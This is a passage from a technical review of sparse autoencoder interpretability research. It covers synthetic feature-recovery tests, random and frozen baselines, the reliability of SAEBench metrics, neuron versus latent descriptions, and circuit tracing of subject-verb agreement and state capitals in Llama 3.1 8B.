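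The study measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. It measured recovery by comparing each planted feature with the latent most similar to it in direction.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other SAEs must have failed because of how they learn.

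In a second version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the activation's projection onto that direction removes 0.34², or about 12%, of its squared length. After 20 such steps, each applied to the remainder, roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%, is left. A careful search over the wrong directions could therefore explain around 90% of the variance, more than BatchTopK achieved. The theorems on unique dictionaries don't rule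 this out, because they apply only when the reconstruction error is much smaller.

When features have unequal frequencies, an SAE can also reconstruct its inputs well while ignoring rare features, because a feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. In the second version, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity and the rarest half for less than 1%, so an SAE could miss the entire rarest half with almost no loss in reconstruction.

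### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations, mainly from the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first version had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. The second had a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The third had random, fixed encoder directions, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

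The researchers measured explained variance and ran three other tests. The interpretability test measures how well a language model can predict, from a written description of a latent, which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latent values for one entity with those for another. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

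These are the headline results, for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

(The paper's detailed results put the interpretability baseline at 0.88.)

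The comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder matched the SAE on editing but scored 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder came close on probing but scored only 0.55 on editing and 0.57 on explained variance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. Let d₀ be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it. The direction

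d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with d₀, so the restriction allows it. Its similarity with u is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of this residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent can learn a great deal about u without breaking the rule.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of falling within the allowed region around any of the starting directions. This is correct, but a latent can help to detect or edit a feature without pointing almost exactly along it. After 10% of training, one of their ordinary SAEs had already reached an explained variance of 0.82, while its directions still had a similarity of about 0.8 with their starting points. The soft-frozen decoder therefore resembles a partly trained SAE more than a random one.

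The researchers also tried stricter limits, which show how the scores depend on the room for learning. The second column gives the highest similarity that a latent can reach with a direction at right angles to its start:

| Similarity to start | Highest similarity to a new direction | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
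| At least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| At least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Even the 0.95 limit closes three quarters of the gap in editing scores between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. Editing scores therefore depend on learned directions, but they stop improving once the decoder has moderate freedom. Probing scores barely change until the limit is removed.

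Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines had freely trained encoders, so the frozen encoder is the fairer random baseline for these two tests. It scored 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 in the headline results also used some information from the data, because its random directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations. With directions drawn uniformly at random, it scored 0.67.

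Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that the two kinds are equally good. The editing test was uninformative at layer 19 of Gemma, where every SAE, trained or frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

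These results support only the conclusion that an SAE can score well on standard tests even if its directions are far from the model's features. They don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment on SAEs.

### Planted features that resemble language

The 3,200 planted features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where an average of 34 features are active at once. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "labrador" implies "dog". Features with the same parent cannot be active together. The dataset also has weaker correlations across features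 and a long tail of rare features.

The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of planted features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that language models also have more features than any SAE has latents. They measured how closely each latent's direction matched a planted feature and how well the latent detected that feature.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction. Their best average F1 score was about 0.88. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the same activations with the correct labels, reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. The information was therefore present and easy to read, but no SAE recovered all of it without labels. When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs caught more occurrences of each feature but also produced more false alarms.

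Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite problem, with the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery. They choose one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, much like the search over random directions described above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. A more powerful encoder can use the overlap between directions to reconstruct activations from the wrong latents. The five-round encoder of Nelson and colleagues may have had the same problem on Pythia.

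The ranking of architectures is uncertain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With a target of 20 active latents, its average similarity to the planted features was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included TopK, and the two groups used different training settings and somewhat different measures. Training details may therefore matter as much as architecture, and the settings could partly explain why three architectures collapsed on the 3,200 features.

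The scoring rule matters too, because comparing latents with planted features one-to-one assumes that each feature is a single direction. In a synthetic test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), each planted feature spanned several dimensions. SAEs recovered the subspaces, but individual latents did not match the features.

### Whether benchmarks rank SAEs correctly

SAEBench includes the probing, interpretability and editing tests that Korznikov and colleagues used. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined these tests and three others, including a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

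The other two ablate latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. It ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most for identifying one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories.

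Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and compared their test scores with how well their directions matched the planted features. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a test put the SAEs in exactly the right order:

| Test | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the type of concept |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.60 |
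| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the most trustworthy of the three metrics, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. For single features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With 10 latents ablated, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the planted features. On real Gemma activations, TPP scores with 50 or more latents ablated fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

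Noise limits what the remaining tests can show. On a public Gemma SAE, Chanin estimated that two single runs of sparse probing with one latent must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the headline results was 0.03, which is too small for one run of this test to detect reliably, even if it is real. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 scores showed differences that were clearly distinguishable from the effects of random seeds and training time, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

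Chanin also tested two damaged versions of a public Gemma SAE. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent activated on the right inputs but added the wrong direction. The other was random throughout, with a threshold that gave the usual number of active latents:

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
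| Larger probing test, 5 latents | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The fully random SAE scored lower on all six tests, which supports the view that Korznikov and colleagues' baselines did well because they had learned something. But a random SAE can still score 0.74 on probing, so an auditor can't judge a probing score without knowing the random baseline. Shuffling the decoder had no effect on the first three tests because they don't use the decoder, so an SAE could get excellent scores on all three and still be useless for steering or ablation.

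### SAEs trained on random transformers

The language model itself can also be random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In an automated interpretability test, latents from the trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores. The gap was wider in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers.

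As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. Interpretability scores were close to chance. The test can therefore detect when there is nothing consistent to describe, and the random transformers must have contained something consistent.

The features an SAE finds in a random network most likely come from the text itself. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where z lists the strengths. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths along new directions, so an SAE can still find the features. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

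On this explanation, the SAEs may have described the random models correctly. Their latents mostly responded to one token or a few, and a random transformer does carry information about which token it received. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. An auditor who finds an easily described latent therefore needs further evidence that the model learned the feature, such as the latent responding to the same idea in different words. SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones; Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores may fail to show it.

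Another check is to test a unit against the wrong description. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE latents with random directions and with the coordinates of the same activation vector, both after a ReLU. It scores each unit on passages written to fit a different unit's name. The unit shouldn't respond to these passages, so a lower score is better. The SAE latents scored 2% to 4%, while the random directions and coordinates scored 36% to 66%. Some of this advantage arises because a random direction has a positive value on about half of all tokens, whereas an SAE is designed to keep most latents inactive. Random directions with high thresholds would be a more demanding baseline.

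### Limiting false discoveries

An auditor who searches tens of thousands of latents for links to one concept will find some links by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every latent an artificial counterpart. The counterparts have the same correlations with one another and with other latents as the originals do, but they add no information about the concept.

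A classifier then learns to predict the concept from the latents and their knockoffs together. Each latent j gets the score

Wⱼ = |weight on the latent| − |weight on its knockoff|

An irrelevant latent is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of latents with scores below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score above t. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method selects latents above the smallest t for which

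(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The method needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The method selected 129 of these at a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

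The 10% limit is only approximate because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents were Gaussian. SAE latents are zero on most inputs and usually can't be negative. Restricting the test to the most active latents also excludes the rare ones that an auditor may care about most.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent that the test rejects may represent something other than sentiment, duplicate another latent, or have an effect too weak to detect in this sample.

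Passing the test also shows only that a latent helps predict the labels. It doesn't show that the latent's direction matches a feature, or that the model uses the latent, which would take an intervention to establish. A random direction could also pass if it happened to pick up enough information about sentiment. Knockoffs reduce the risk of chance findings, but they don't replace a random baseline.

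### What planted features cannot settle

Researchers generate the activations in synthetic tests as sparse sums of fixed directions, so these tests can't show whether a language model's activations have that structure. An SAE that fails such a test has a problem that would remain even if they did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue from the failures in their tests that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the assumption that activations have this structure. But a real model could also break the assumption, for example with quantities that vary along a curve.

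Even if the assumption is right, nobody knows how many features a language model has, how common they are or how strongly they are correlated. Researchers have to choose these values when they make artificial data, and their choices can change the results. In Chanin's study, the correlation between SCR scores and true recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across four versions of the artificial data, although three of the versions had only five trained SAEs each. Brain researchers had the same difficulty with their simulated boxes.

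Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best argument that their artificial data are realistic is that several patterns from real models reappear in them. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs do well on both the artificial data and SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. But Chanin then used the artificial data to judge SAEBench. Agreement between the two makes both more credible, though a shared mistaken assumption could also produce it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing the assumption by building artificial data on rival theories of features and seeing which data make SAEs behave most as they do on language models.

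These datasets also can't show whether neurons or latents are better units. They consist of random directions in a space with no privileged basis, so an analysis of single coordinates would fail by construction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test on the model under study, and comparing the evidence for it with the evidence for other kinds of unit.

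## Whether neurons or learned features are easier to describe

To test whether latents are easier to describe than neurons, researchers need a description of each unit and a way to score that description. People can write and score descriptions for a few hundred units, but an SAE usually has 16,384 to 262,144 latents, according to *DECODE* (2026), so researchers mostly use language models for both.

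### How a language model describes a unit

The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a description of every neuron in GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues used a version of it on Pythia-70M, with these steps for each unit:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and convert the unit's activation on every token to a whole number from 0 to 10.
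2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the numbers, and ask what the unit responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the number for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations over these 640 tokens.

A description scores 1 if it predicts the activations perfectly, and about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the real activations. The descriptions of the first five latents in one of their SAEs scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one that scored 0.55 was about the letter W and words beginning with it, and the one that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object".

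SAEBench's interpretability test is simpler, because the second model only has to predict which texts activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions.

### What the score leaves out

A description can be too broad and still score well. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" but is described as "the word 'stop'". Suppose the test fragments contain ten of these cases, all equally strong, and one other "stop". The correlation is then about 0.95, although in ordinary text the description would be wrong whenever "stop" follows any other word.

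The test also gives little weight to weak activations, because half of its fragments come from the unit's strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a rarely active unit, the test amounts to distinguishing large activations from zero. This probably favours latents, which are sparse by design. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring using only random fragments, scores fell considerably, but latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

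Random fragments create a different problem for rare units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on one token in 10,000. A random sample of text may mention neither. A description that leaves out Los Angeles would then get a perfect score, because "inactive" is always the right answer. In their test, a model sees three texts with low, medium and high activation and ranks them using only the description. They tried it on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped strong and medium activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features on the ordering test, for 67 when the test was to predict numbers, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring.

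A low score may also mean that the describer missed a pattern, as GPT-4 sometimes did when the pattern depended on the previous or next token. The partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a high score doesn't show that a latent matches a feature of the model.

### Comparisons in language models

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of 150 latents from the residual stream with those of 150 units from each of four other sets: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and ICA components. Latents had the highest average score in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage over any of the other sets.

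ICA was the best of the alternatives, even though it learned from only about 4 million activations, while the SAEs learned from between 5 and 50 million. Cunningham and colleagues attribute ICA's success to its search for non-Gaussian directions. Directions with higher kurtosis tended to have better descriptions, but the correlation was weak, between 0.15 and 0.24.

The residual stream's coordinates, which aren't neurons, scored no better than random directions. In MLP layers, many latents were easier to describe than the neurons, but many others were never active. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score.

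Bricken and colleagues made a more direct comparison between latents and the 512 true neurons of their one-layer transformer. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a random selection of 162 neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The ratings covered 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong, rather than only each unit's top examples. The scale went up to 14 points and covered confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the active tokens and the unit's effect on the logits. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about the unit.

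The language model Claude did better with latents than with neurons in two automated tests. In the first, it used a description of each unit to predict the unit's activations on 540 tokens, with half of the examples spread over the unit's whole activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for latents. In the second, it used the description to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

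This is the best evidence in favour of latents, because it covers weak activations and doesn't rely on a single scoring method. But the model was tiny, one of the researchers was the human judge, and the researchers had excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents that were rarely or never active.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They compared 100 random MLP neurons with 100 random latents from an SAE that had about a million latents and was trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described each unit and predicted its activations, and the latents again scored significantly higher on average. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

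*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tested whether the SAE's latents merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Similarly, when Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, he found that 92% of latents had directions spread over more than ten neurons.

Even good latents were less specific at low activation. One that responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring the opposite error, in which a latent stays inactive on text that fits its description. An auditor watching for deception would care most about this error, which absorption can cause.

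### People looking at image models

Image models are convenient for human tests because people can take in a page of example images at a glance. *Network Dissection* (2017) gave some early evidence that neurons are better units than random directions. It counted how many visual concepts matched single units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and then rotated the layer's activations at random. Fewer concepts matched as the rotation increased.

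Learned directions did even better in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), describes three experiments with participants from a pool of 560 people. The participants found learned directions easier to interpret than neurons, especially in the deepest layers. The learned directions also contributed more to the model's decisions.

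Human tests need baselines too. In a common design, people see the images that activate a unit most and least strongly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which should have left people guessing. They still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the image that looked like the least activating ones. An earlier study had rated the first model's neurons as slightly easier to interpret, by 83% to 80%, but the second model's neurons score higher relative to these baselines. Using this design to compare neurons with latents would require a separate baseline for each.

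People's confidence is a poor measure of their accuracy. Across six image models, they felt most confident about the latents of DINOv2 but were worst at predicting where in a new image those latents would be active.

### Better descriptions of neurons

Low scores for neurons may partly reflect poor descriptions. Choi, Huang and colleagues described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an improved method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). A language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each set of top-activating examples, a second model scored them by using them to predict activations on new text, and the researchers kept the best one for their database.

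Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring one described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", and the lowest-scoring one mentioned technical information and official documentation.

The researchers also treated positive and negative activations separately, since neurons in this model can have either. One neuron's most negative activations occurred on places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast". An analyst who ignored the sign would have mixed these two clear, related meanings and might have called the neuron polysemantic.

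Automated descriptions of 100 random neurons scored 0.61 on average, while those written by a human expert, who could see the scores and revise, averaged 0.55. The model that predicted the activations had learned from similar automated descriptions, which may have raised both scores. When an ordinary model made the predictions, the automated descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34. OpenAI's original neuron descriptions averaged about 0.15, but for a different model and different texts.

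Most of the test texts were again top examples, so these scores don't show that each neuron has only one meaning. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also didn't run their method on latents, whose scores might have improved as much. Arora and colleagues argue that any new method for learning features should be compared with MLP neurons, and that neurons still need better descriptions.

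Neurons do have a clear cost advantage. Describing every neuron cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the Gemma Scope SAEs for two fairly small models contain tens of millions of latents. At the same price, describing 10 million latents would cost about $460,000.

### Latents that mix or repeat meanings

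An average over random latents can hide problems in the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang ran their ordering test on more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by dominance, the share of an SAE's total activation that a latent supplies. The most dominant quarter had a perfect ordering 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest and about 17% for guessing. The gap between the groups was small, though statistically significant in five of seven SAE designs.

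Duplication was a larger problem. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as average. Someone reading the descriptions might not notice the duplication, because latents with similar directions can be active on different text and so have different descriptions.

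This weakens the assumption that each latent is one clean unit. It doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe, because the study didn't score any neurons.

### Networks built to have readable neurons

Developers could also build a model whose neurons are easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing neurons to be sparse, but gave up on the idea. Neurons had several meanings even in models where only one neuron was active at a time, which made superposition impossible.

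A simple example shows why training can give one neuron two meanings. The neuron is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the second case because its loss is lower.

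A much wider layer reduces the need to share. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. On every token, only the eight largest activations in a layer are kept and the rest become zero. They scored 100 random neurons from this model and from ordinary dense models, asking GPT-4o-mini to say which of 20 new texts activated each neuron:

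| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss, but needed eight times as many neurons to reach that loss. Width alone explains little of the gain, since the dense model of equal width scored only 0.667.

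The result doesn't refute Bricken and colleagues, who argue that a second meaning may make a neuron more useful, not that every neuron must have one. The active test texts were weighted towards strong activations, so the test could have missed weaker second meanings. Children's stories also contain far fewer concepts than the text used to train commercial models.

The researchers then used the model to test SAEs by training one on the output of an MLP layer, with the correct number of latents and the correct number active. The direction that each neuron adds to the residual stream had an average similarity of only 0.47 to the closest latent. A transcoder for the same layer reached 0.71. In this model, an auditor who relied on the SAE would get a poor approximation of neurons that were already readable.

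### Readable units and the model's output

All these scores mainly measure how well a description fits the text that activates a unit. A unit can have an accurate description and still hardly affect the model, as with the French neuron in the larger Pythia model.

One alternative is to describe a latent by the next tokens its direction makes more or less likely. This works for many latents, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that other latents' directions don't concentrate on any token.

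A description of when a latent is active can also disagree with a description of its effect on the output. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one latent that was active on "the" and another that was active on possessives such as "whose". They were almost never active together, and an auditor would label them differently. But their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the logit of the test token "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61).

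For some latents, the description does match the effect. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent can change what the model writes. Because the activation was so far outside its normal range, the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the latent when it processes ordinary text about San Francisco.

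## Tracing a computation through neurons and through learned features

To explain how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", an auditor needs a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Clear descriptions of individual neurons would be little help if every circuit contained thousands of them. An early comparison suggested that circuits are far smaller when built from latents than from neurons, but it didn't use true neurons. When Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with true neurons in 2026, the difference almost disappeared.

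### How to score a circuit

Suppose the behaviour is choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". A natural measure, m, is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Researchers compute it for four versions of the model:

- m(M), for the intact model
- m(∅), with every unit ablated
- m(C), with everything outside the circuit ablated
- m(C̄), with only the circuit ablated

These tests usually use mean ablation. Two scores follow:

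faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good despite the name. If the four values are 4, 0, 3.6 and 1.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.3. The circuit can do most of the task alone, but the rest of the model can still do 30% of it, so the circuit has missed something.

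Researchers can't test every possible circuit, so they first estimate how much each unit matters and keep the units with the highest scores. The fastest estimate multiplies the change in a unit's activation between two contrasting prompts by the gradient of m, the rate at which m changes with that activation. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all units. But a gradient describes only very small changes, so a method called integrated gradients moves the activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on the other and averages the gradients along the way.

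### Latents against coordinates

Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 nodes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 of what they called neurons to explain half. Ablating a few SAE latents was enough to destroy the performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

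Those "neurons" were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, not true neurons. The SAE circuits also had an advantage because they included "error nodes", which contain whatever each SAE failed to reconstruct, 1% to 15% of the variance. In Pythia-70M, each error node holds 512 numbers but counts as one unit. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair and also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance, while removing the others did less harm.

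### The same tasks with true neurons

Arora and colleagues ran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same four kinds of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

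For each type, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the verb's subject was singular or plural.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons in the MLP's hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the hidden layer's privileged basis. One neuron can change all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output, so preserving its effect might require thousands of output coordinates.

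The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every activation.
2. Hold three things constant at the values they had on this prompt: the attention weights, the number that rescales the residual stream, and part of the MLP's nonlinearity. The model's output stays the same, but most of its operations are now simple weighted sums.
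3. Halve the gradient wherever the gated MLP multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
4. Calculate the gradient of m for every neuron in one backward pass.
5. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts.
6. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, and test the circuit in the original model.

Llama's nonlinearity, x · s(x), where s(x) is a number between 0 and 1, shows why the second step helps. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the input no credit for the output. RelP treats s(x) as a constant 0.22 and gives the input credit for −1.28 × 0.22, which is the whole −0.28. The third step prevents double counting. If the MLP multiplies 2 by 3, ordinary gradients credit each factor with the full 6, for a total of 12, so RelP halves each credit to bring the total back to 6.

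With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. RelP also needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. It helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons also performed about as well as SAE latents, even though the SAE circuits again had the advantage of being able to include error nodes.

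This is good evidence against the claim that neuron circuits must be much larger. It's weaker evidence about the behaviours that interest auditors, because each task was a choice between two verb forms in a fixed sentence pattern. Even these circuits are hard to read once they include connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

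The labels can also hide what a circuit does. One neuron in layer 17 had an automatic label about words for "qualities or categories", but the researchers read its top examples and found that it responded to plural nouns in several languages, which is the information the task requires.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the 50 questions about state capitals. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced the Dallas question through learned features in a different model and found that that model first retrieves the state and then its capital.

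For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. The trace returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand because the descriptions seemed especially meaningful:

| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
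|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" |
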